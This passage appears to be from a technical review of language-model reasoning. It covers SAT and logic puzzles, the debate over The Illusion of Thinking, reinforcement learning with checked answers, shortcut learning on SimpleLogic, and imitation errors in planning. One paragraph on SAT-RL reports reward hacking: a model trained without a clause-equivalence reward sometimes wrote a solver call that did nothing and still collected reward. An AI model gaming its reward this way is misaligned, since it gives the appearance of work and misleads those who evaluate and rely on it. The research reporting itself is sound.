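| Linked variables, 50 clauses: correct verdict | 93% | 98% | 100% |
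| Linked variables, 50 clauses: valid values | 0% | 8% | 8% |

Most of Llama 3.3's correct verdicts seem to come from a bias toward answering "satisfiable". It called 88% of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable and almost never produced valid values for the linked variables.

The other two models show how losing track of the state can affect results. With 50 clauses, they nearly always gave the right verdict, but only 8% of their assignments satisfied every clause. Fifty clauses link 25 variables to the free ones, and a model that gets each of the 25 right with probability 0.9, independently, gets them all right only 7% of the time. The low score is therefore compatible with a fairly low error rate per variable. The results also show that a yes-or-no test can overstate reliability, because a user who needed an actual guest list would nearly always have received a faulty one.

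### The same problem in a different form

Es-sebbani and colleagues then changed how the formulas were presented without changing the answer. A method that depended only on the logic would give the same results. Shuffling the clauses changed performance in every family. It improved results for the linked variables, possibly because seeing related clauses together had led the models to commit early to a wrong structure.

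Adding irrelevant clauses about new variables, while keeping the original clauses the same, also lowered performance in three of the four families. The researchers also took a formula of 50 clauses and added a copy of it with renamed variables. The models could have solved the original and reused the result, but the doubled formula was about as hard for them as one with 100 different clauses, and their reasoning text rarely mentioned the repetition.

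Wording mattered when it hid the problem's structure. The six fixed wordings, which included rules about door locks and team assignments, gave similar results. But when another language model rewrote each clause as a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story, performance fell by about 25 points. The rewriting could have introduced errors, although an automatic check confirmed 95% of the clauses at the first attempt and the researchers used a fixed wording for those that kept failing. So much of the difficulty was probably in extracting the clauses from the story, before any deduction.

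Verma found a larger effect of form with formulas based on the pigeonhole principle, which says that four pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only three holes. These formulas are standard examples in logic, and their variables and clauses usually appear in a regular order. Verma took five of them, with three to seven holes, and made 15 versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the text. Llama 3.3 correctly called all five originals unsatisfiable, but only 7% of the altered versions. The obfuscated planning tasks mentioned earlier also change how a problem is written without changing its logic.

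Verma tested whether Llama 3.3 had memorised the standard form by giving it satisfiable formulas made to look like pigeonhole problems. The model wrongly called 19% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size, so the familiar look had some influence but didn't determine the answer in most cases. Llama 4, a newer model, failed on all five originals and did about equally badly on the altered versions, so the effect doesn't hold for every model.

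Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 too did worse when problems changed form. They translated their 3-SAT pairs into vertex cover problems, in which the task is to decide whether a limited number of points in a network can touch every link. The translation preserves the answer, but at 25 variables GPT-5's pair score fell from 79% to about 27%. The standard translation makes the problem much longer, which may explain some of the drop.

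### Problems that are hard for solvers

If language models searched the way solvers do, they should most often fail on the problems that take a solver longest. Random formulas can't test this cleanly, because the hardest ones also have a characteristic number of clauses per variable, which could affect a language model's answers regardless of difficulty. Verma compared two kinds of formula with almost the same number of clauses per variable but very different difficulty for a solver.

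Both kinds of problem describe a network of roads. The task is to select roads so that the number meeting at each junction is odd or even, as specified. Every selected road has two ends, so the junction counts must add up to an even number. If the specified counts require an odd total, no selection can work, and a reader who notices this can settle every such problem at once. A typical SAT solver, however, reasons from clause to clause, and how much work it does depends on the network's shape. Its proofs can be short for a ladder-shaped network but must grow exponentially for a densely interconnected one, known as an expander. With about 60 variables, the solver Glucose ran into contradictions 51 times as often on expanders as on ladders.

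Verma gave 243 formulas to each of three language models and found no consistent pattern:

| Correct verdicts | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladders (easier for the solver) | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expanders (harder for the solver) | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Difference, in points | +20 | −32 | +17 |

Pooled accuracy across the models was 1.7 points higher on the ladders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models did worst or nearly worst on dense random unsatisfiable formulas, which were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for the SAT solver Glucose. Llama 4 got none of them right.

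This is good evidence that a solver's difficulty doesn't predict these models' errors, but the comparison is weaker than the 51-fold gap suggests. The language models received formulas of only 12 to 30 variables, and at 12 to 24 variables Glucose hit contradictions only about three and a half times as often on the expanders as on the ladders. Also, every ladder and expander formula is unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on them is how often it answers "unsatisfiable". Differences in accuracy between the two kinds may reflect what prompts a model to give that answer rather than success in finding a proof.

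None of the three is a reasoning model. Verma planned to include one, GPT-OSS 120B, but left it out of the main results because it gave no readable verdict on 78% of the formulas. In a separate test, the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote more text on the ladders than on the expanders when limited to about 16,000 tokens. The difference disappeared with larger formulas and a limit of about 33,000. The length of its reasoning, like the other models' accuracy, didn't consistently follow how difficult the formulas were for the solver.

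### Stopping too early

A reasoner can also miss a case without making an invalid step. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from algebra. The problem is to count the whole numbers k from −500 to 500 for which log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) has exactly one real solution. Removing the logarithms gives a quadratic equation, and the obvious approach is to look for values of k at which its two roots coincide. These are 0 and 8, but 0 is excluded because log 0 is undefined. This approach misses the negative values of k, for which the quadratic has two roots but only one is in the range where the logarithms exist. Combining these 500 values with k = 8 gives the correct answer, 501.

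The small language model Qwen3-4B examined only the coinciding roots, kept the invalid value 0, and answered 2. It failed in all eight attempts. After training on logic problems, it also examined the roots outside the permitted range and answered correctly in seven of eight attempts.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, provides the best-known evidence that language models cut their reasoning short on hard problems. The study used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, several pairs of people cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be together. In Blocks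 World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart that answers without long reasoning. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used less text. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

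More surprisingly, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but began to write less close to the point of collapse, leaving much of their 64,000-token allowance unused. On the puzzles they failed, they often settled on a wrong answer early. They did no better when the researchers gave them an explicit algorithm, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out steps accurately as well as finding a method.

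ZebraLogic, a 2025 benchmark by Lin and colleagues, had already pointed to a similar decline in accuracy on puzzles that give clues about the people in a row of houses and ask who lives where. With five houses and five attributes, such as nationality and pet, there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ possible arrangements. Adding a sixth house and a sixth attribute raises this to 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Sun and Meel list ZebraLogic among the benchmarks that show a "curse of complexity", in which accuracy drops as the number of constraints and possible arrangements increases.

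### The replies to *The Illusion of Thinking*

Critics objected within days that Shojaee and colleagues had wrongly counted some answers as failures of reasoning. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, gives the most detailed version of this objection.

The original study's clearest error was in its River Crossing test. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study tested such sizes and scored every answer as a failure, so those results show nothing about language models. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition. With N pairs and a boat for k people, the puzzle is solvable only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, which for k = 3 means at most five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the test to fewer than six pairs.

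Lawsen's second objection was that some answers were too long for the models' output limits. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the list. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, so no system could have listed the 32,767 moves needed for 15. But most of the models failed before they reached nine disks, which take only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models stopped early to avoid excessive length, citing outputs that gave this reason.

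*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, so lack of space was not the main reason for failure. The test does not show whether the models could have continued, but an abbreviated list is still a failure for a user who needs every move.

Lawsen then asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that these models could state the method, but not that they could have followed it for thousands of steps. The Tower of Hanoi program is also a standard exercise that probably appeared many times in their training data. In practice, a language model that can run code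 has little need to write out the moves itself.

The sharpness of the collapse is also weaker evidence against genuine reasoning than it seems. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, propose that accuracy should decline gradually as puzzles grow if a model reasons step by step, and fall abruptly if it relies on rough patterns. But a system that gets each move of the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.99, whatever the number of disks, would complete the puzzle 53% of the time with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine. The fall is abrupt because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Utsho and colleagues give the formula behind these figures, the per-move accuracy raised to the power of the number of moves, which undercuts their proposed distinction.

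The remaining evidence supports a narrower finding, that the language models of early 2025 often could not carry out a simple procedure for hundreds of steps in text alone. The Checker Jumping results support this independently of the argument about length, because even 20 pieces need only 120 moves. The models' reasoning also became shorter near the point of collapse, though this may reflect a tendency to abbreviate long answers as much as an inability to continue. Lawsen adds that in Blocks World the models were told to find the shortest solution, which is much harder than finding a valid one, while the simulator accepted any valid solution.

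The main reasoning models in the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, have all had several successors. Utsho and colleagues included some newer models, among them GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, in a test of nine puzzles. Performance still fell steeply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%, and typical errors included breaking rules and losing track of the puzzle's state. But Corrêa and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.1 Pro against planning programs contradict the Apple study's broader claim that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning. Problem size still matters, but the sizes at which models failed in 2025 don't show where current models fail.

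### Training on logic problems with checked answers

Logic problems suit reinforcement learning because a program can generate as many as needed and check every answer. Wang and colleagues built a generator called ScaleLogic to find out how far such training can extend a language model's reasoning. Each problem gives a list of facts and rules in ordinary sentences with made-up words, then four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows. Each of the other three would also follow if the generator had not removed or altered one fact or rule in its proof, so the model generally has to work through the proofs to tell the conclusions apart.

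One study trained Qwen3-4B on logical proofs, rewarding it only for the right final answer. The proofs varied in depth, meaning the number of levels of reasoning between the given facts and the conclusion, and in the kinds of rule they used, from plain "if-then" statements to a richer logic with "and", "or", "not" and "for all". The number of training steps T that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy at depth D fitted a power law, T ∝ D^γ. With plain if-then rules, γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed. With the richest logic, γ was 2.60, so doubling the depth required about six times as much training. Starting with shallow proofs and gradually moving to deeper ones reduced the training needed.

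Training extended the range of problems the models could solve, but a limit remained. Models trained on the richest logic, with proofs up to depths 12 and 14, still did better than chance on somewhat deeper proofs but only guessed at about three times their training depth. Wang and colleagues argue that better training can therefore address failures in long reasoning, and that these failures are not built into the network's design. Their results support the claim that training can raise the limit, but not that it can remove it.

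The study also tested six existing models without extra training, using 30 problems at each depth. GPT-4o was close to chance by depth 8. The reasoning models' accuracy fell later, but all of them had declined markedly by depth 32, where Qwen3.5-397B was still above chance. At depth 28, the specially trained 4-billion-parameter model got 40% right, and only Qwen3.5-397B matched it. The six included no Anthropic or Google model and only a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the test doesn't show how the strongest systems would perform.

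Rewarding a model for its final answer might encourage lucky guesses or invalid shortcuts. Wang and colleagues checked 1,768 solutions with correct final answers from a model trained at depth 8, and found that most of the reasoning was valid even though the training had never rewarded valid steps. They extracted the statements from each solution, and a theorem prover showed that 94.6% of the statements followed from the given facts. Each solution contained about 50 statements, so nearly three were unsupported on average, though the extraction program may have mistaken some temporary assumptions for claims. In 89% of the solutions, the final answer followed from earlier statements.

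The gains carried over to other logic problems. On 500 multiple-choice ZebraLogic puzzles, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 75.1%. When the same model was instead trained to imitate correct written proofs, it scored higher on ScaleLogic itself (97%, against 90% for the rewarded model) but fell to 4% on ZebraLogic. Rewarding the model at random left its ZebraLogic score slightly below where it started. So the improvement depended on rewarding correct answers, not just on exposure to logic problems.

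Sun and Meel's SAT-RL trains models to write a program that passes the problem to a solver, so their scores measure how well they translate a story into clauses more than how well they deduce. The training starts with worked examples of such programs and continues with reinforcement learning. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses slightly more than 1, so blind guessing on a yes-or-no question scores worse on average than declining to answer. The model earns a further point if its clauses are logically equivalent to those used to generate the story.

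With this training, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B answered 97.2% of the 525 SAT story puzzles correctly, ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Its starting score of 14.1% exaggerates the improvement, because the untrained model put fewer than a fifth of its answers in the required format. On Enigmata, a broader puzzle collection it had not trained on, its score rose from 33.9% to 59.9%, while the two larger models scored over 70%.

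When the reward included no point for equivalent clauses, the model sometimes wrote a program that only loaded the solver and printed a message, which earned a small reward for running without errors. Its accuracy was still 91.2%, but only 80.6% of its solver calls contained the right clauses, so at least one answer in ten was correct even though the solver had worked on the wrong problem or on none at all. With the point included, 94.0% of the translations were correct.

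## Why training on labelled examples can miss the rule

A supervised reasoner can do well on new problems without having learned the rule that determines the answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They trained a network until it got nearly all of a held-out test right. It then did little better than guessing on the hardest problems from a second generator, which drew on exactly the same class of problems.

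### SimpleLogic

The class of problems is called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts about a person called Alice, some if-then rules and a query. The answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and at most four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions, and no problem needs more than six levels of reasoning. Every sentence follows a fixed template and the meanings of the adjectives play no role, so neither wording nor general knowledge can help or mislead. Here is a small example with five rules:

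```
Facts:   Alice is kind.  Alice is tidy.
Rule 1:  If kind, then calm.
Rule 2:  If calm and tidy, then proud.
Rule 3:  If proud, then loud.
Rule 4:  If loud and shy, then rude.
Rule 5:  If rude, then shy.
```

Forward chaining, the algorithm from the wiring example, solves this in rounds. It starts with a list of established statements, "kind" and "tidy". In the first round, only rule 1 has all its conditions on the list, so it adds "calm". In the second, "calm" and "tidy" add "proud", and in the third, "proud" adds "loud". The fourth round adds nothing, because rule 4 requires "shy", which only rule 5 can add, and rule 5 requires "rude", which only rule 4 can add. The query "Alice is loud" is therefore true, with a depth of three, and "Alice is rude" is false.

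### Weights that would solve every problem

Zhang and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 Google transformer that researchers often train further to classify texts. They proved that an n-layer BERT with suitable weights can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 reasoning steps.

The proof constructs the weights. The first layer turns the text into one record per rule, with up to three conditions and a conclusion. Each adjective in a record has an identifying code and a number that shows whether it is established. A fact becomes a rule whose condition always holds, and rules with fewer than three conditions get extra ones that always hold.

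Each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer's input, matches each condition with the conclusions that carry the same code and copies their truth value. The copy is slightly inexact, so an established condition gets a value between 0.8 and 1, and any other condition gets a value between 0 and 0.2. For a rule with three conditions, the values add up to at least 2.4 if all three are established and at most 2.2 if any is not, so the layer marks the conclusion as established only when the sum passes a threshold between 2.2 and 2.4.

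The standard BERT has 12 layers, enough for ten steps. When Zhang and colleagues programmed these weights into it, it solved every problem up to that depth. Neither this model nor the transformer that Pan and colleagues constructed shows whether training would find such weights.

### Training and testing with different generators

The researchers wrote two generators to produce labelled examples for training BERT. Drawing problems uniformly from the whole class would not have worked, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The *rule-priority* generator picks facts and rules at random, then computes the answer by forward chaining. The *label-priority* generator first decides which adjectives are true, then picks facts and rules consistent with that. Either can produce any SimpleLogic problem. Each supplied 560,000 examples, spread evenly over depths 0 to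 6.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
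| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

The last two rows show results for an obvious remedy, training on both kinds of data. It worked for both generators, but accuracy fell again on a slightly altered label-priority generator whose problems tend to have more alternative proofs.

The often-quoted 57.3% accuracy is the lowest of seven depths. Averaged over all seven, the network trained on rule-priority problems got 88% of label-priority problems right. The network trained on label-priority problems transferred much worse and, oddly, did better at depth 6 than at depth 2. A network that applied the rule correctly for a few rounds and then ran out of layers would do worse at depth 6.

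### Counting rules instead of applying them

Suppose someone adds a sixth rule to the example, "If tidy, then shy". Now "shy" is established, so rule 4 applies and "Alice is rude" becomes true. Adding a rule can create new conclusions but never remove existing ones, so problems with more rules tend to have more true queries.

In the rule-priority data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A program could use the number of rules as a statistical shortcut: if it answered "true" whenever there were more than 40 rules, it would often be right without using their content. Other shortcuts include the number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule. A rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one.

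Shortcuts stop working when the generator changes. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, measured many of them on their own versions of the two datasets. How often the query appears as the conclusion of a rule correlated at 0.49 with the answer "true" in rule-priority data, but only at 0.09 in label-priority data. The ratio of rules to facts correlated at 0.44 with "true" in label-priority data and at −0.14 in rule-priority data, so a network that relied on it would tend to give wrong answers after the switch. The number of facts was negatively correlated with "true" in label-priority data, although adding a fact to a given problem can never make a conclusion false. This is possible because correlations across a dataset also depend on how the generator combines facts and rules.

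Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT used the rule count by building a rule-priority dataset in which "true" and "false" were equally common at every rule count up to 80. The original network's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this dataset, so it had been using the count. A new network trained on the balanced data reached 68.1% on label-priority problems at depth 6, up from 57.3% for the original. This recovers about 11 of the 38 points lost in moving from rule-priority to label-priority problems. Other shortcuts may well explain the rest, but the experiment did not test them.

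Balancing the data for several shortcuts at once soon requires generating many more problems. If a share p of the problems in a group are true, balancing true and false answers without shrinking the group means generating 1 / (2(1 − p)) times as many problems and discarding the surplus. Of the problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, which requires about 5.5 times as many. Restricting the group to a narrow range of conditions per rule raises the factor to 20, and also fixing the number of rules at 58 raises it to 56. Zhang and colleagues concluded that removing all shortcuts from the data is infeasible.

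### The argument

The argument that BERT did not learn to reason has four premises:

1. The network has enough capacity, because some setting of its weights solves every problem.
2. The training data cover the whole class, because every problem has some chance of appearing.
3. The rule is constant, because the right answer to a problem does not depend on which generator produced it.
4. Accuracy still falls when the generator changes.

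A network that applied the rule would be right whatever the source of the problems. If the rule stays the same and accuracy falls when the source changes, that is enough to show that the network was not applying the rule. The conditions on capacity and coverage bear on why it failed, and are meant to rule out that the network was too small or that the test contained something it could not have met in training.

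A network that has not learned the full rule may still have learned part of it. BERT scored 96% on label-priority problems at depth 3 after training only on rule-priority problems, which is consistent with partial learning. The argument also does not rule out learning the rule through training, and work from 2025 and 2026 has identified several conditions under which this happens.

### Capacity and depth

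A transformer has the capacity to solve SimpleLogic problems because they have at most six levels. Each layer does limited work, so a network that has to answer without writing out intermediate steps can't follow chains of unlimited length. If widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve deduction problems of every depth this way.

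Vompa and Tammet repeated the experiment with small transformers based on the more recent Llama 3 design, trained from scratch on rule-priority problems. With ordinary training, an eight-layer network averaged 87.9% on new rule-priority problems and 56.8% on label-priority ones. The failure therefore also occurs in models other than BERT. It was more severe here, although the two studies balanced their test problems differently.

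Adding layers did not improve the accuracy of a network trained only on answers. In the best answer-only setup, accuracy on label-priority problems was 65.6% with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32. A *corrective objective* did improve accuracy. It trains the same weights on two tasks for each problem: giving the answer immediately and writing out the steps of forward chaining. The written steps are not part of the network's input when it gives the immediate answer, so training on them can improve that answer only by changing the weights.

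With this objective, deeper networks were much more accurate. Immediate answers to label-priority problems were right 85.7% of the time with 8 layers, 96.6% with 16, 99.3% with 24 and 99.9% with 48. These networks had two other aids: matched training pairs and a setting that let every part of the problem use information from every other part.

These results support the distinction between what a network can represent and what it can learn. Six rounds of forward chaining should take roughly six layers, yet the networks needed many more to become reliable, and Vompa and Tammet do not fully explain why. The results also do not contradict the original finding about labelled examples, because the corrective objective trains networks on worked solutions as well as labels. Vompa and Tammet's eight-layer networks all scored below 66% on label-priority problems when trained on answers alone.

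### What the training data reward

SimpleLogic contains about 10³⁶⁰ problems, so a training set of 560,000 includes only a tiny fraction of them. Although any problem could have appeared in the training set, the examples that did appear may not rule out every shortcut.

Vompa and Tammet found a more efficient way to weaken shortcuts than discarding surplus problems. For each training problem, a program makes a near-copy with the opposite answer. To turn "true" into "false", for instance, it may delete a rule that the proof needs and add a decoy with the same conclusion. The two problems then have almost the same number of rules, facts and conditions. In rule-priority data, this cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. Some weaker correlations remained, and a network might still combine features in ways that these correlations don't measure.

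In networks with the corrective objective, the near-copies raised average accuracy on label-priority problems from 77% to 85%, even when the total number of training examples stayed the same. But when they were added to ordinary training on answers alone, accuracy on rule-priority problems fell from 87.9% to 55.7%. Without the shortcuts, the network learned almost nothing. It had apparently relied on them because training could not produce a better method, so cleaner data alone are not enough.

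Work on graph connectivity explains more exactly how data can favour a shortcut. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of them linked, and the task is to determine which nodes are connected by a path. This is like deduction with rules that have a single condition and work in both directions. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains.

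The correct algorithm starts with a table A that has a 1 wherever two nodes are linked or identical and a 0 elsewhere. Its k-th power, Aᵏ, has a positive entry exactly where two nodes are at most k links apart. An attention layer can multiply three copies of its current table, so each layer triples the distance covered. Ye and colleagues proved that L layers can handle distances up to 3^L and, if the weights are not negative, no further. Two layers reach nine links, the length of a ten-node chain, so the networks had enough capacity for the graphs they failed on.

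The cause was in the training data, where some connected nodes in the random graphs were more than nine links apart. A two-layer network cannot detect such distant connections by multiplying tables, but it can get the correct label by assuming that two nodes are connected if both have many links. Every such pair therefore reinforces this shortcut. The rule is constant, as the argument requires, but the network could not compute all of it. When the researchers removed all graphs with such distant pairs, the same kind of network solved the two-chain graphs. Removing too much did harm, however, since one-layer networks trained only on distances well within their reach did not extend the method to longer ones.

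This can't be the cause of BERT's failure on SimpleLogic, because its 12 layers were enough for every problem in the data. The graph task also provides richer supervision, since a 20-node graph comes with an answer for each pair of nodes, while a SimpleLogic problem comes with one "true" or "false". The proofs about training assume a simplified transformer with non-negative weights and a particular kind of random graph, though the experiments included standard transformers.

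### Writing out the steps

In all these failures, the network had to answer immediately. A written chain of thought removes the limit on depth, because the network can carry out one step, write down the result and use it in the next step. In Vompa and Tammet's tests, an eight-layer network trained to write out forward chaining got 81.1% of label-priority problems right without any of the other aids, compared with 56.8% for immediate answers. With all the other aids, it got 97.4% right, compared with 85.7% for immediate answers.

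The written steps helped most on problems deeper than any in training. At depths of 7 to 12, the eight-layer network with all the aids got 87.1% right with written steps and 62.7% without, while a 128-layer network got 98.3% with them and 93.2% without. But when the problems also had up to 60 adjectives, twice the training maximum, even the 128-layer network got only 83.0% right with written steps. It had learned something close to the rule, but not a procedure that works at any size. Errors in the written steps were either conclusions that no rule supported or valid conclusions that the network missed.

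General-purpose language models show the same contrast. Vompa and Tammet gave SimpleLogic problems to open models with about 30 billion parameters. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on label-priority problems fell to chance by reasoning depth 2. With a chain of thought, Qwen3 30B stayed above 90% on both kinds of problem.

The length of problem a network can learn to reason through can depend on the structure of the task. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied problems where the solver must find the final state after a series of changes to a starting state. They proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to solve these from worked steps. If exactly one change leads from any state to any other, as with turns of a six-position dial, training on short problems carries over to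 much longer ones. If many changes have the same effect on a state, as when someone follows one card through shuffles of five cards, training carries over only to a fixed multiple of the training length, because the redundant changes draw the network's attention away from the line it needs. Each round of further training on the network's own solutions can then double the length it handles.

Huang and colleagues' training data included the steps. Rewarding only the final answer is closer to learning from labels, and Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied whether a network trained this way can learn to write useful steps, in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. In their task, the network receives the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, along with a starting node, and must give the last node of that node's chain. It writes one node after another until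 it reaches an end.

They proved that the result depends on easy examples. If a fixed share of the training problems start within a few links of the end, the network learns to follow the chain link by link in time polynomial in the chain's length, and the method works from any starting point. If every problem starts far from the end, the network remains almost unchanged even after exponentially long training. An untrained network that starts far away will probably jump between the chains before it finishes and is then equally likely to end on either one, so the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good.

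An experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct produced a similar pattern. The model solved systems of equations in which some variables depend on others, and every test problem had difficulty 15. Training only on problems of that difficulty gave an accuracy of 52.9%, while training on an even mix of difficulties 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mix of difficulties 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although it included no problems as hard as those in the test. In a version where the relevant variables formed a single chain, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back and then computed the values in order.

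This is the clearest exception to a broad reading of the 2022 result, since rewarding only right answers led to a general method. It does not contradict what Zhang and colleagues found, because BERT had no room to write intermediate steps. BERT's training data contained as many problems of depth 0 as of depth 6, so it did not lack easy examples. The proof covers only a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, and the model must start with a slight bias toward moving forward along the chain. The experiments relax most of the proof's other assumptions, but those on language models test only one family of arithmetic problems.

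## Trained networks on plans, puzzles and chess

Misclassifying one SimpleLogic problem doesn't affect how a network does on the next, because the problems are separate. In a plan, however, each step changes the starting point for the next. A network that imitates an expert learns only from situations the expert reached. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation the expert would have avoided, where its training examples are little help.

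### How mistakes add up in imitation

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived a limit on the damage. For a task with T steps, let ε_t be the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert at step t, in the situations that the expert reaches. Let ε be the average of ε_t over all T steps. An ordinary test on held-out expert data estimates ε.

In the worst case, the network never recovers from its first mistake and every later step is wrong as well. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 wrong steps, including step t itself. Until then the network has acted exactly as the expert would, so the probability that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. Adding up over all the steps gives

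expected wrong steps ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ ε_t = T²ε

If a wrong step costs at most 1, the extra cost compared with the expert is also at most T²ε.

A network might have a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 50-step task. If it never recovers from a mistake, step t is wrong with probability 1 − 0.99^t, which gives an average of 10.9 wrong steps over the task. If it recovers immediately from every mistake, the average is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. With 100 steps, the averages are 37.2 and 1. The network would score 99% on the expert's data in either case.

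The bound allows 25 wrong steps in the 50-step task. A network reaches this figure if it gets the first step wrong half the time and would make no other mistakes on the expert's path. Its average error rate is still 1%, but half of its runs fail from the start.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger in 2011. The network acts, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the network reached, and these answers are added to the training data for the next round. The error rate ε is now measured on situations the network itself reaches, so a rate of 1% means an average of 0.5 mistakes in 50 steps, whether or not the mistakes are related. If one mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost over T steps is at most about uTε. It therefore grows in proportion to T as long as mistakes are easy to repair. If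 the truck has left Paris without its package and there is no road back, u can be as large as the number of remaining steps, and the extra cost can again grow with T². The method also needs an expert that can say what to do in unusual situations, and a network that can learn those answers well enough.

### Language models trained on plans

Fine-tuning a language model on finished plans teaches it to imitate them. In training, the model predicts each action from the correct earlier actions, but in use it has to predict from the actions it has already written, which may be wrong.

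Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on solved tasks from ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The planner Probe supplied the plans. The researchers used 4,000 tasks per domain, 40,000 in all, and kept a fifth for validation. The network received the domain and task files in PDDL and wrote a plan, which VAL checked.

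The network's plans were valid for 82.9% of 1,000 new tasks from the domains it was trained on, but for none of 500 tasks from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase. The plans for the unseen domains were mostly well formed and seldom broke a precondition, but they went in loops or got no closer to the goal. The network apparently learned something general about how to write legal actions, but not how to choose useful ones in a new domain.

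The researchers then trained three variants. The first used arbitrary symbols in place of all meaningful names, with different symbols in each task. The second wrote the same plans in a more compact format, without step numbers or brackets. The third started from an early version of the second and continued with reinforcement learning, in which the network wrote several plans for each task and VAL scored them. A valid plan earned 1 point, a plan that had only legal steps but missed the goal earned 0.1, and a plan with an illegal step lost 0.1.

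| Valid plans | Original | Renamed | Compact | Compact, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90% | 100% | 4% | 92% |
| Maintenance | 98% | 0% | 99% | 98% |
| Parking | 56% | 45% | 62% | 14% |
| Satellite | 16% | 13% | 16% | 34% |
| Average of all ten domains | 82.9% | 71.4% | 72.2% | 78.1% |
| Two unseen domains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Belcamino and colleagues conclude that the network depends heavily on surface form, but the averages overstate this because most of each drop comes from a single domain. Without Maintenance, renaming lowers the average from 81.2% to 79.3%. Without Blocksworld, the compact format lowers it from 82.1% to 79.8%. The collapse to 4% may be partly training instability, since the researchers trained each variant only once and the original network's Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over three passes through the data.

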